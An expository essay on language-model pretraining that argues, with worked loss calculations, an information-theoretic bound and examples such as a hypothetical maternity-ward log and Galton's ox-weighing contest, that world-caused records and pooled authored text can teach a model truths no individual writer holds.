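# Tables, logs, measurements and program outputs in language-model training: text caused by the world rather than by beliefs

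## Text caused by events and text caused by beliefs

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text by training on an enormous collection of documents. People wrote most of them, including news stories, manuals, arguments and fiction. But an event or a machine determined the content of some lines. For example, a weather station logged a temperature, a program crashed and printed an error, or a football match ended 2–1 and the score went into a table. The person who published such a line may have had no opinion about what it would contain, and nobody has read most of the lines in a long server log. Anyone asking whether a language model can know more than the people it learned from has reason to look at these lines separately.

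### How a model learns from text

The model processes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters, including punctuation marks (Shanahan, 2022, *Talking About Large Language Models*). A figure such as 18,412 might reach the model as three tokens, "18", a comma and "412". Shanahan (2024) writes in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that a large language model is, strictly speaking, a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next.

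Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses unfinished sentences to show how much a model can learn this way. A model needs some arithmetic to complete "The square root of 4 is" and some literary history to name the author of *A Room of One's Own*. A model that often meets "The professor said that he" may also learn to connect professors with men only, so pretraining passes on habits of writing along with facts.

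A penalty, the loss, drives the learning. For next-token prediction it is the cross-entropy:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, $\theta$ is the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gave to the actual token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training changes the parameters in small steps, each of which should lower the average loss.

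The formula contains no term for truth, which Shanahan illustrates with two prompts. "The first person to walk on the Moon was" calls for Neil Armstrong, and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring calls for the Shire. The model performs the same operation on both, although the first answer depends on a fact about the Moon and the second on a novel.

### What a training corpus contains

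*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a model whose developers published all its training data, describes a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% come from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.89% from code on GitHub. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) divides about 10.6 trillion tokens into web and general knowledge, source code, and mathematics. Neither report has a separate category for temperatures, scores or program outputs. These appear within the other categories, as a results table on a sports page or a column of measurements in a PDF. Some are removed before training. *Common Corpus* (2025), which describes a large open collection, reports removing tabular data files from the code section, along with the error reports that Python prints when a program fails, which it classes as "non-informative".

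General descriptions of training data tend to overlook measurements, logs and program outputs. Shanahan refers to a vast public corpus of "human-generated text". Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes the training documents as the work of individual people with goals, and argues that a model can infer properties of whoever probably wrote a passage. This account fits an editorial well but fits a tide gauge's readings poorly.

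### A test for single tokens

A token belongs to a record, or world-generated text, if it would have been different had the world been different and the writer's beliefs the same. An instrument, a program, a rule-governed game or an observed event determines a record's content. Other tokens belong to authored text, whose content comes from the writer's beliefs, wishes or imagination.

The philosopher Kendall Walton used much the same test on photographs. *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* explains his view that if your ancestor had been smiling, the photograph would have looked different, regardless of anyone's state of mind. A realistic painting may also vary with the sitter, but only through the painter's mind. A machine that takes in light and prints a description of the scene in words would produce a record. Walton imagined such a machine, as the blog post *AI can’t let me see Karl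 Marx* (2022) recounts.

Here is an invented match report, with the league's results table underneath:

> Northbridge beat Easton 2–1 on Saturday in front of 18,412 people. "They were the better side throughout," said the former striker Tom Hale. Northbridge will win at Calder next week.

| Home | Score | Away | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northbridge | 2–1 | Easton | 18,412 |
| Calder | 0–0 | Westhaven | 9,067 |

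Suppose a reporter wrote the prose, and the league's computer filled in the table from the referee's electronic report and the turnstile counters.

| Tokens | What fixed them | Different world, same beliefs: different token? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2" and "1" in the table | The goals that counted | Yes | Record |
| "18" and "412" in the table | The turnstiles | Yes | Record |
| "the better side throughout" | Hale's judgement | No | Authored |
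| "will win at Calder" | The reporter's expectation | No | Authored |

The prediction is the clearest of the four cases because nothing that happens at Calder next week can change it. The table omits the dash in "2–1" and the comma in "18,412" because they come from convention rather than from the match or anyone's opinion. Much of any record is conventional text like this.

The "2–1" that the reporter typed is harder to classify. The reporter looked at the scoreboard, formed the belief that the score was 2–1, and wrote it down. Taken literally, the test makes this authored text, because a reporter who had misread the board would have typed the wrong score. But the belief only relays the figure. Anyone else who can read a scoreboard would have typed the same token, whereas another pundit might well have preferred Easton. It seems right to count a faithfully copied figure as a record and to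 attribute any errors to the copyist.

Hale's verdict raises a different difficulty. If he had said something else, the reporter would have quoted that instead. The quotation is therefore a record of what Hale said as well as an opinion about the match, and the test gives an answer only once we specify which part of the world is supposed to vary.

None of this makes records accurate. A turnstile can stick, and 18,412 is then a false attendance figure that the world nonetheless caused.

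Records come in four main kinds. The example lines are again invented.

| Kind | Example line | What fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | `14 March, 06:00 UTC, air temperature 3.2 °C` | A thermometer |
| Program outputs and logs | `sum(range(101))` followed by `5050` | A running program |
| Game and sports records | `34. Qxf7# 1–0` | The position on a chessboard and the rules |
| Experimental results | `Salt water: 31 of 60 seeds germinated. Tap water: 52 of 60.` | The seeds, under conditions that someone arranged |

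People still influence all four. A chess player chose to capture on f7, though the rules alone made the move checkmate, and somebody decided to count seeds rather than leaves.

Text written by a language model belongs with authored text, even though a program produced it, unless something fed the model a fresh reading or ran code it wrote. Training data now contains plenty of model-written text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) names synthetic web text among the main ingredients of its mixture. In the test, the model's parameters take the place of a writer's beliefs. If the score at Northbridge changed but the parameters and prompt did not, the model would write the same words, apart from random choices.

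### Older versions of the distinction

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguished natural meaning, as when spots mean measles, from nonnatural meaning, as when three rings on a bus bell mean the bus is full. Spots cannot mean measles in a patient who doesn't have it, but a conductor can ring three times by mistake when half the seats are empty. Records have features of both kinds. The weather caused the reading "3.2 °C" much as the illness caused the spots, but the reading uses conventional symbols and can be wrong. *Natural Meaning for Natural Language* discusses such instruments and concludes that the boundary between natural signs and language is at least blurred.

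American evidence law has had to make this distinction because the hearsay rule restricts the use of people's out-of-court statements to prove what they assert. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Searching & Seizing Computers and Obtaining Electronic Evidence in Criminal Investigation Manual* treats a letter stored on a computer as a human assertion subject to the rule, but phone toll records and GPS data as products of a process, which fall outside it. Emails are mixed because they combine an automatic header with a human message.

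A mark on a map can fall on either side of this distinction, depending on how it was placed. Kozinski (2015) wrote in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* that a labelled pin a person places by hand is "classic hearsay", but a pin that Google Earth places from typed coordinates is not. Courts treat whether the program works properly as a separate question, under the rules of authentication. The law is stricter about copying than the football example was, since it treats business transactions that a clerk typed in as the clerk's assertions.

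It is still disputed how much human involvement a record can have and still count as a machine's work. In *State v. Lester*, Earls (2025) held for the North Carolina Supreme Court that automatically logged phone records are a machine's work alone, comparing them to the trace of a seismograph, and extended the idea to laboratory instruments. Dixon, in *Machine-Generated Data, Lab Tests, and the Confrontation Clause*, objects that someone has to prepare the sample and calibrate the instrument. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, likens the reliability problems of AI output to those of expert witnesses, which is consistent with classifying model-written text as authored.

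### Truths no author holds

A "truth no author holds" is a true statement that no writer represented in the training data believes. The simplest example is a single reading in an unread log. The log correctly records that the air was at 3.2 °C, but nobody believes it because nobody has looked. Patterns across many records are more interesting examples.

Suppose that everyone who writes about Northbridge's league believes home sides win 80% of their matches, while the tables show that they win 45%. Suppose also that nothing else in the text helps to predict a result. If a model gives a home win the probability $p$, its average loss on whether the home side won is

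$$-0.45\log p - 0.55\log(1-p).$$

A model that sets $p = 0.8$, matching the writers' belief, has an average loss of 0.99 per match. Setting $p = 0.45$ reduces the loss to 0.69, the minimum. Training on the results therefore pushes the model toward a figure that no author believes, while training on the writers' columns pushes it to predict that they will write "80%". Neither effect determines what the model would answer if asked how often home sides win.

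People can sometimes derive a truth that nobody already believes. Anyone with the tables could count the home wins. Nobody has a belief about the product of two forty-digit numbers that no one has ever multiplied, but arithmetic textbooks explain how to calculate it. By contrast, if nobody counted the crowd at a match in the 1890s and no trace of the number survives, no reasoning from the surviving text will recover the true attendance. The multiplication example matters for the evidence later on, because a model that produces a truth no author holds may have worked it out from authored text, without the help of any record.

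This distinction matters in practice for questions to which people do not know the answer. People can still check some answers, such as proofs and working programs. They can check many others only against their own knowledge, and beyond it they will struggle to tell a correct answer from one that sounds like a good expert. If the model learned something from pretraining about these questions besides human opinion, developers can at least try to extract it. Otherwise, the model can at best predict what people would say.

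If a writer's beliefs determine the words of a text, the text contains no information about the world beyond what those beliefs already contain. This is a reason to suspect that authored text cannot teach a model truths that no author holds. It also suggests a strong claim, that records are the only part of pretraining that pushes a model toward such truths. That claim would be false if records had too little effect to matter, or if authored text also pushed a model toward those truths.

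## The argument that opinions alone can teach only opinions

Suppose that beliefs determined every word of a training corpus. A drought could then affect the newspapers only by changing what some reporter believed. If every reporter missed it, the articles would be the same as in a wet year, and a model trained on them could not distinguish the two years. The argument that opinions can teach only opinions generalises this case, and a few lines of information theory make it exact.

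### From the world to the page

Let $W$ be the state of some part of the world, such as whether there was a drought. Let $B$ be everything the writers believe, and $T$ the text they produce. The argument assumes that influence runs along a single chain:

$$W \to B \to T$$

Each arrow stands for a direct causal influence. No arrow runs from $W$ straight to $T$, and the whole argument depends on that absence.

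If the chain is right, beliefs screen off the world from the text. Once you know what a writer believes, also knowing the state of the world doesn't help you predict what they will write. For instance, if a columnist believes that home teams win 80% of games, learning the true rate would not change your forecast of what the columnist will write.

Mutual information, written $I(W;T)$, is the average amount by which seeing $T$ reduces uncertainty about $W$. It is zero when the two are unrelated. The conditional version, $I(W;T\mid B)$, is the same reduction for someone who knows $B$ already. Screening off therefore means

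$$I(W;T\mid B)=0.$$

There are two ways to add up the information that beliefs and text together carry about the world, and they must agree:

$$I(W;B)+I(W;T\mid B)=I(W;T)+I(W;B\mid T).$$

Since $I(W;T\mid B)$ is zero and $I(W;B\mid T)$ cannot be negative,

$$I(W;T)\le I(W;B).$$

By the data-processing inequality, writing down beliefs can lose information about the world but cannot add any. Suppose a yes-or-no question has even odds, and a writer believes the right answer four times in five. The belief carries 0.28 bits of the one bit needed to settle the question. If writing errors then reverse one answer in ten, the text carries only 0.17 bits.

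Training adds another link, from the text to the model's parameters, and the same inequality applies there. A larger model or a better learning algorithm may extract more of the text's information about the world, but no more than the writers' beliefs contained.

That limit is higher than it may look, because $B$ covers the beliefs of all the writers together, and two people may each hold half of a discovery. The inequality also doesn't limit what can be learned about mathematics, because mutual information measures only uncertainty about how the world happens to be, and the product of two numbers could not have been otherwise. Finally, writers sometimes reveal facts they do not believe, in which case the chain itself is wrong. These are possible ways around the argument that don't require records.

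### A second path

A thermometer that prints to a file gives the world a route into the corpus that avoids beliefs. With $R$ for the records, the picture becomes

$$W \to B \to T, \qquad W \to R.$$

The model now learns from $T$ and $R$ together, and the ceiling rises:

$$I(W;T,R)\le I(W;B)+I(W;R\mid B).$$

The new term, $I(W;R\mid B)$, is the information that records add for someone who already knows everything the writers believe. It is zero for a log that some writer has read in full and remembers, but can be large for a log that nobody has opened.

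This is still only a limit on what the corpus contains. Whether training moves a model toward the truth depends on the loss.

### A maternity ward at full moon

Many nurses and midwives apparently believe that more babies are born during a full moon. Margot (2015), in *No Evidence of Purported Lunar Effect on Hospital Admission Rates*, cites anecdotal evidence of the belief and reviews decades of birth data that do not support it.

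A hypothetical maternity ward averages 20 births a night, regardless of the phase of the moon. Nine in ten people who write about the ward say that a full moon raises the number to 24, and the rest say 20. A computer logs the date, the phase of the moon and the number of births each night, but nobody reads the log.

If births occur independently at a steady rate, the nightly count follows a Poisson distribution, which Margot also uses for hospital admissions. With an average of $\lambda$, the probability of exactly $k$ births is $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k/k!$. Treating the count as a single token, the loss on that line is minus the logarithm of this probability:

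$$\lambda - k\ln\lambda + \ln k!$$

Now compare a model that expects 20 births with one that carries the folk belief over to the log and expects 24. On a full-moon line with $k$ births, the folk model's loss is higher by $4 - k\ln(24/20)$. The true average of $k$ is 20, so the average extra loss is

$$20\ln\frac{20}{24}+4 = 0.354 \text{ nats},$$

or 0.51 bits. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural, and equals 1.44 bits.)

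A single night's count can be misleading. A full-moon night with 25 births favours the folk belief by 0.56 nats, while one with 17 counts against it by 0.90. Over thirteen full moons, about a year, the average difference adds up to 4.6 nats, so the year's log is typically about a hundred times as probable if we assume 20 births as it is if we assume 24.

Training responds to the slope of the loss. If a model's expected count of births on full-moon nights is $\lambda$, the average loss changes with $\lambda$ at a rate of $1-20/\lambda$. At 24 the slope is one sixth, so each training step tends to lower the expected count. At 20 the slope is zero, so training no longer tends to change it. As with the home wins, training on the log moves the model toward a figure that few writers believe, whereas training on the opinion pages does not.

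But the push acts on what the model predicts in logs. Here are three models, with the loss that each incurs above the minimum:

| Predicts in essays | Predicts in the log | Extra loss per essay figure (nats) | Extra loss per full-moon log line (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "24" | About 24 | 0 | 0.354 |
| Mostly "24" | About 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly "20" | About 20 | 1.76 | 0 |

The model in the middle row does best because it predicts the folk belief when the text looks like an essay and the real count when the text looks like a log. The model in the bottom row, which predicts the real count everywhere, does worst of the three on essays because it gives "20" a probability of 0.9 where nine in ten writers put "24".

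A very crude model might be able to store only one full-moon figure, which it would use in both essays and logs. With nine essay figures for every log line, its loss would be lowest at the overall average of about 23.2, which matches neither the popular belief nor the truth. A capable language model can recognize a log from its column of dates, so it can fit both kinds of text by predicting one figure in essays and another in logs. The loss does not determine whether the model also reconciles the two.

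### The noise floor

Even a model with the correct mean of 20 births cannot predict whether tonight's count will be 17 or 25. Its average loss on a log line is 2.91 nats, the entropy of a Poisson distribution with that mean. This is the noise floor, the part of the loss that no predictor can remove because the tokens are random even given all available information. The folk belief, which is wrong by a fifth, raises the average loss on those lines to 3.27 nats, an increase of only 12%.

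How much of a number looks like noise depends on what other information the predictor has. *Does the Lunar Cycle Affect Birth and Deaths?* (Gans and Leigh, 2015) analysed Australia's daily births from 1975 to 2003, some 7.1 million in all. The average was 671 a day, with a standard deviation of 114. The year, the day of the year and the day of the week accounted for 89% of the variance, leaving a standard deviation of about 38. So a predictor with a calendar can account for most of what would otherwise look like noise. Some of the remainder may be predictable from other information, since Poisson counts with the same average would have a standard deviation of only 26.

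The moon did not help predict births. After accounting for the calendar, Gans and Leigh estimated that full moons added 0.74 births a day, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.9 to 3.4. If births rose by one fifth, as the folk belief in the invented ward holds, there would be 134 extra births a day across Australia.

Smaller errors take much more log data to correct. *An Overview of Monthly Rhythms and Clocks* describes an early study of around 250,000 births that found a birth rate 2–3% above average near full moon. Suppose a model predicted a 2% rise at the ward, or 20.4 births. Its extra loss would be 0.004 nats per full-moon line, about one-ninetieth of the extra loss from predicting 24, because the penalty grows roughly with the square of the error. The ward would need about ninety years of full moons to provide as much evidence against 20.4 as one year provides against 24, though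 national totals would provide it far sooner.

A model can also learn something false from a short log. Margot reanalysed a Spanish study of 447 hospital admissions for gastrointestinal bleeding, which reported 1.04 admissions a day at full moon and 0.59 otherwise. A model that fitted those figures closely would learn a lunar effect. But four other days of the lunar cycle had nearly as many admissions, and the study's method of assigning dates to the cycle may have inflated the full-moon count. Training rewards agreement with the frequencies in the log, whether or not they reflect a lasting pattern in the world.

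It can be hard to tell which patterns in data are real and which are due to chance. *Exploring the mystical relationship between the Moon, Sun, and birth rate*, a study of 13,349 births in Udine, found that the moon's phase made no difference, but that 50.63% of births took place while the moon was above the horizon, which it reports as statistically significant. If the moon is up half the time, though, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven.

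### Predicting people and predicting events

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that learning from human text does not limit a model to human ability. He pointed out that much text records findings and events rather than conversation. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, and a news story reports events that perhaps no human could have foreseen. Predicting such text well takes more ability than writing it. Similarly, he argued that anyone can make up a word, but guessing the next word a particular stranger will make up would take an extraordinary mind.

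The results sections and news stories belong on the second path, from world to record, and there the argument applies exactly to the ward's log. The invented word comes from the writer's head, so a predictor might need enormous ability to guess it and would still learn nothing from it about maternity wards. The data-processing inequality limits information but not ability, so a predictor could be far cleverer than every writer and, with only their essays to go on, still have no evidence of what the ward's log contains.

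The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit agreed in the comments that learning to imitate humans does not limit a system to human ability, but he thought Yudkowsky's argument was faulty. Yudkowsky had argued that predicting text is a harder task than being a human. Kulveit replied that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that doing so perfectly would be just as hard as predicting text perfectly. Physicists searching collision data for the Higgs boson, for example, were predicting sensory input. He thought the difficulty of perfect performance reveals little about a system with limited resources, just as people's attempts to predict lottery numbers reveal little about human abilities. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only to refute the claim that imitation limits a system to human ability.

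Kulveit's lottery is an example of the noise floor. A model that knew every night's exact count at the ward would have a lower loss than any real model, but that does not make such a model any more attainable. Another commenter doubted that existing architectures, with realistic amounts of data, could come anywhere near perfect prediction. A third replied that perfection was irrelevant because what mattered was the direction in which training pushes a model that is already about as good as a human. The ward example supports that reply. When the model's expected count is 24, training pushes it down toward 20, however far the model is from predicting everything else. How much a real model gains from many such corrections is an empirical question. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, said something similar about the wider dispute. He expected AI to transform the world well before models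 came close to the theoretical limit.

Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that language models can predict what a person would say but "don't have the ability to predict what will happen." He also said that they have no ground truth, meaning no way to check whether an output was right. Patel objected that next-token prediction does involve predicting what comes next and updating on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response.

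The argument describes a corpus made up entirely of authored text, but it is wrong about the ward's log. The model gives a probability to each possible count, the log contains a 17, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave to 17. The model is therefore predicting an event, with the event itself as the ground truth.

Sutton's reply to Patel contains a better objection. A system that acts can find out what its actions lead to, and Sutton wants AI systems to learn what he calls a transition model, which predicts the consequences of actions. The ward's log shows how many babies are born under the ward's usual practices, but not what would happen if the staff stopped inducing labour on weekdays, unless they once tried it. Some records, especially those of experiments, contain both an action and its result, but a model in pretraining cannot choose which experiments its data will include.

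By 2026 Sutton was putting more emphasis on how much nobody has written down. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that the internet is finite and the world is massively bigger than anything stored there. He called synthetic data "a big mistake" because a program that generates it can only portray a small, simplified world. The chain supports part of this, because a model that writes new text from what it has already learned adds a link after $T$, and further links cannot increase the information about $W$.

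One of the interviewers, Sonya Huang, suggested that developers could use the loss to judge which synthetic data was worth having. Sutton's cofounder Khurram Javed answered that human experts would still have to work out what data to generate. The judgment would also depend on what text the developers measured the loss on. A synthetic dataset full of 24s would do badly if they used fresh ward logs, but well if they used essays.

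Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, had taken the opposite side from Sutton in a 2023 interview with Patel. He said that a model has to understand the reality that produced the next token to predict it well. For example, a model could work out people's thoughts, feelings and ideas from what they write. He thought a good enough model could then extrapolate how someone wiser than anyone who exists would answer. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people.

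His principle gives different results on the two paths. The reality behind a token in the ward's log is a night of births, while "24" in an essay comes from the writer's belief. A model that understood essayists perfectly would know why they believe more babies are born at the full moon, and would predict that they will keep saying so.

The imaginary wise person might doubt the folk belief without seeing any birth data, because some people have attributed the effect to lunar tides, and elementary physics counts against that explanation. Margot notes that nearby cars and buildings exert far stronger tides on a patient than the moon does. So extrapolation from authored text can sometimes correct a popular error with knowledge from other writers. But it could not supply the figure of 20 if no writer knew how busy the ward was.

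### When tracking the truth helps

Sutton and Sutskever both reason from the training task to what a model must be like inside. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think this kind of inference can go wrong. Sceptics such as Shanahan argue that a language model knows nothing because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's training objective does not determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product. In earlier work they gave the example of an investor who cares only about profit and therefore forms beliefs about companies. They also allowed that in some settings accurate beliefs bring no advantage, so whether a model has them is largely an empirical matter.

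Writers are right about many things, and on those subjects a model could predict essays equally well by tracking what is true or what people commonly say. Where the two differ, as they do on the full moon, common opinion is the better guide to the essays and the truth is the better guide to the ward's log. Training on records therefore encourages a model to represent the truth separately from popular belief, but not to use that representation outside the records.

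Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. In the model with split predictions, the figure of 20 would be accurate, and the model would use it, but only in logs.

Later training might link the two predictions. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a case against attributing beliefs to purely pretrained models need not apply to chat models, because developers also train chat models to give answers that people rate highly, and the ratings partly reflect truthfulness. But the ratings also depend on what the raters believe. A rater who thinks that full moons bring 24 births and never checks the log will favour "24", so the information again comes through $B$.

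Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single hidden quantity, inferred from a model's outputs and interpreted as its degree of belief, would predict its responses to new prompts. They found that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs, and that this kind of predictability generally rises with capability. This makes a sharp split between a model's predictions for essays and for logs somewhat less likely in the strongest models. It does not show which figure a model would predict, since one that predicted 24 births everywhere would be as consistent as one that predicted 20.

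## Truths that authored text can yield without records

A corpus of pure opinion can push a model toward truths no author holds, so records are not the only part of pretraining that can do this. Opinion can do it by several routes, all of which are less reliable when every writer makes the same mistake.

### Averaging away separate errors

In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards, 787 of which were usable. His *Vox Populi* (1907) reported a median guess of 1,207 pounds and an actual weight of 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, used the worksheets to correct the median to 1,208 pounds and the ox's weight to 1,197. The mean guess, which Galton gave only after a reader asked about it, was also 1,197 pounds.

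Most individual guesses were much worse. A quarter of the competitors guessed 1,162 pounds or less, a quarter guessed 1,236 or more, and the standard deviation was about 62 pounds. To see why the mean did so well, write each guess $g_i$ as the true weight $w$, plus a bias $b$ that all the guessers share, plus a personal error $e_i$:

$$g_i = w + b + e_i$$

If the personal errors are independent, average zero and have standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared error of the mean of $n$ guesses is

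$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With 787 guesses and a standard deviation of 62 pounds, the second term is a typical error of 2.2 pounds. More guesses shrink that term but not the first. If a thick winter coat had made the ox look 40 pounds heavier to everyone, the mean would have been about 1,237 pounds. A thousand times as many guesses would have cut the random error from 2.2 pounds to 0.07 but left the mean 40 pounds too high.

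The essays about the invented maternity ward have this problem. Their average for a full moon is 23.6 births, and more essays in the same proportions would not bring it closer to the true figure of 20.

The crowd in Plymouth also knew a lot about cattle. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, suspected that the great majority of entrants in such competitions were butchers, farmers or others in the trade, whose work required them to judge the meat on a live animal. Their beliefs carried information about the ox, and averaging their guesses gave more of it than any one card contained. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits the information in a text to what its writers collectively know.

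According to Wallis, the worksheets show that only one entrant guessed the ox's weight correctly, at 1,197 pounds, so strictly speaking one author did hold this truth. But nobody could have identified the winning card without weighing the ox or taking the mean of the guesses.

A language model trained on the cards doesn't take their mean unless something makes it. Its loss is lowest when it reproduces the whole spread of guesses, so an answer sampled from it will be about as far off as a typical competitor's. Pooling happens more easily with answers that are simply right or wrong. If a hundred people sit a long exam, and each knows a random 60% of the answers and makes scattered mistakes on the rest, the right answer to almost every question will be the most common one. A model trained on their answers could then score close to 100% by always giving its most probable answer, although each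 person scored about 60%. Many of them believed each right answer, but nobody believed the full set. The same effect may help explain why some chess models outplay the people whose games they learned from.

### Combining what different writers know

In Raynaud's phenomenon, blood stops flowing to the fingers in the cold. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, the information scientist Don Swanson (1989) recalled finding a possible treatment by reading two unconnected sets of medical articles. In outline, one set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and the other that Raynaud's patients tend to have unusually viscous blood. Together they implied that fish oil might help, which nobody had proposed before Swanson published the argument in 1986.

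Swanson called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge". As *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains, the method is to look for one literature that links A to B and another that links B to C, where no article links A to C. Swanson, who was not a physician, also used it to connect magnesium with migraine.

The articles made the fish-oil treatment plausible, but only an experiment could show whether it worked. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial that gave 32 patients capsules of either fish oil or olive oil and timed how long they could be exposed to cold before an attack. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31 to 47 minutes after six weeks. Swanson cited an early report of the trial as support for his method. According to the full report, fish oil helped patients with primary Raynaud's,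 which occurs on its own, but not those whose Raynaud's accompanied another disease.

The literature also implies many other links. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes software that ranked everything the medical literature connected indirectly with Raynaud's. Fish oil ranked 1,025th when the software counted shared connections, and 1,512th under a statistical measure of their strength. For migraine, magnesium ranked 166th and 458th by the same two measures. The ranks suggest that a system which combined beliefs mechanically would produce a long list of candidates, with little in the text to show which were true. They aren't a fair test of Swanson's method, because he did not search in this open-ended way.

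A later project used a program to do the reading. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) trained a small neural network on about 3.3 million scientific abstracts. The network was trained only to predict which words appear near a given word, a simpler version of what a language model does. Training assigned each word a list of 200 numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts ended up with similar lists.

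The researchers then ranked materials by how well their lists matched the one for "thermoelectric", which describes a material that can turn a temperature difference into electricity. Some materials ranked high even though no abstract had mentioned them alongside thermoelectricity. One of these, CsAgGa2Se4, tended to occur near "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "photovoltaic applications", and many known thermoelectrics are chalcogenides with a band gap.

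To test the rankings, Tshitoyan and colleagues trained separate versions of the model on the abstracts available before each year from 2001 to 2018, then checked whether researchers later studied the top-ranked materials as thermoelectrics. Materials in the top 50 were on average eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. The version trained on abstracts from before 2009 ranked CuGaTe2 in its top five. Researchers reported it as a thermoelectric in 2012, and it turned out to be one of the best.

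This is good evidence that predicting words can point to facts no writer has stated. But the eightfold figure measures which materials scientists chose to study, not which ones worked, so a program that had only learned where materials scientists would look next could do equally well. A second comparison avoids this problem. Among 7,663 compounds that no abstract had linked to thermoelectricity, the top ten had an average power factor (one ingredient of thermoelectric performance) 3.6 times that of the whole group. Those power factors came from physics calculations, which are only roughly accurate. For 83 materials with laboratory measurements, the calculations had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the measured power factors. The text-based ranking had a correlation of 0.59, though the abstracts may have discussed some of those results.

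Both projects relied on measurement indirectly, since somebody had studied the blood and the compounds before writing about them. But the measurements did not have to be in the corpus. Swanson could work from the researchers' published conclusions, which expressed their beliefs. This is an exception to the claim that only records can help, although it works only where the separate beliefs are roughly right.

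### Deduction and the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, combination can lead to certainty. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

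Observing the world can't settle a question about prime numbers, so this truth could only be derived. Many mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, but no author knew the steps of the proof or that they fit together.

The proof is also poor evidence about pretraining. Developers train models like Claude further after pretraining, in part by rewarding solutions that pass a check, and this later training may account for much of the skill involved. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge also guided the approach until near the end. Lean's acceptance or rejection of each step is a program output, and therefore a record. The episode shows how far reasoning can go starting from what people have written. Learning what next-token prediction on authored text contributes would require a model that had only been pretrained, on a corpus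 without program outputs.

Deduction is less help with facts that could have been otherwise. Writers can't deduce the number of babies born in a particular ward from the axioms of arithmetic alone. They also need a premise about the ward, and if that premise is wrong, careful reasoning will carry the mistake through to the conclusion.

### What a writer's wording gives away

Iris Murdoch's last novel, *Jackson's Dilemma*, came out shortly before doctors diagnosed her with Alzheimer's disease. Some readers took its style for an experiment in form, or for a caricature of her earlier work. In a 2005 study, the neurologist Peter Garrard compared the book with two earlier ones, *Under the Net* and *The Sea, The Sea*, using features of language that researchers had already measured in living Alzheimer's patients. *Detecting Dementia Using Lexical Analysis* (Pattison, Begde and Wilcockson, 2026)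 summarizes the results: the sentence structure had changed little, but the variety and choice of words differed clearly. Garrard thinks a deliberate experiment is unlikely to have reproduced so exactly the signs of a disease Murdoch did not know she had.

Pattison and colleagues also describe a later study that found signs of decline in books Murdoch wrote in her late forties and early fifties. The same study found no such decline in P. D. James, who went on publishing until she was 88.

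Their own subject was Terry Pratchett, who learned in December 2007 that he had a rare form of dementia. For 33 of his Discworld novels, they divided the number of different adjectives by the total number of adjectives. The ratio first fell below their threshold in *The Last Continent*, published nine years and seven months before his diagnosis. That date deserves some caution because the threshold came from the same novels, only four of which appeared after the diagnosis, and the ratio had been falling throughout his career. Ordinary ageing might eventually have taken it below the threshold, and the study had no healthy novelist for comparison.

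*Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018) used the Facebook posts and medical records of 683 emergency-department patients, 114 of whom had a diagnosis of depression. It included only posts from before the first recorded diagnosis. Given one patient with depression and one without, the model rated the patient with depression as more at risk 69% of the time, where chance would be 50%. This rose to 72% with posts from only the last six months before diagnosis, and fell to 62% with posts that stopped three months before it. Patients who were later diagnosed wrote "I", "me" and "my" more often, and used more words about sadness, loneliness and pain.

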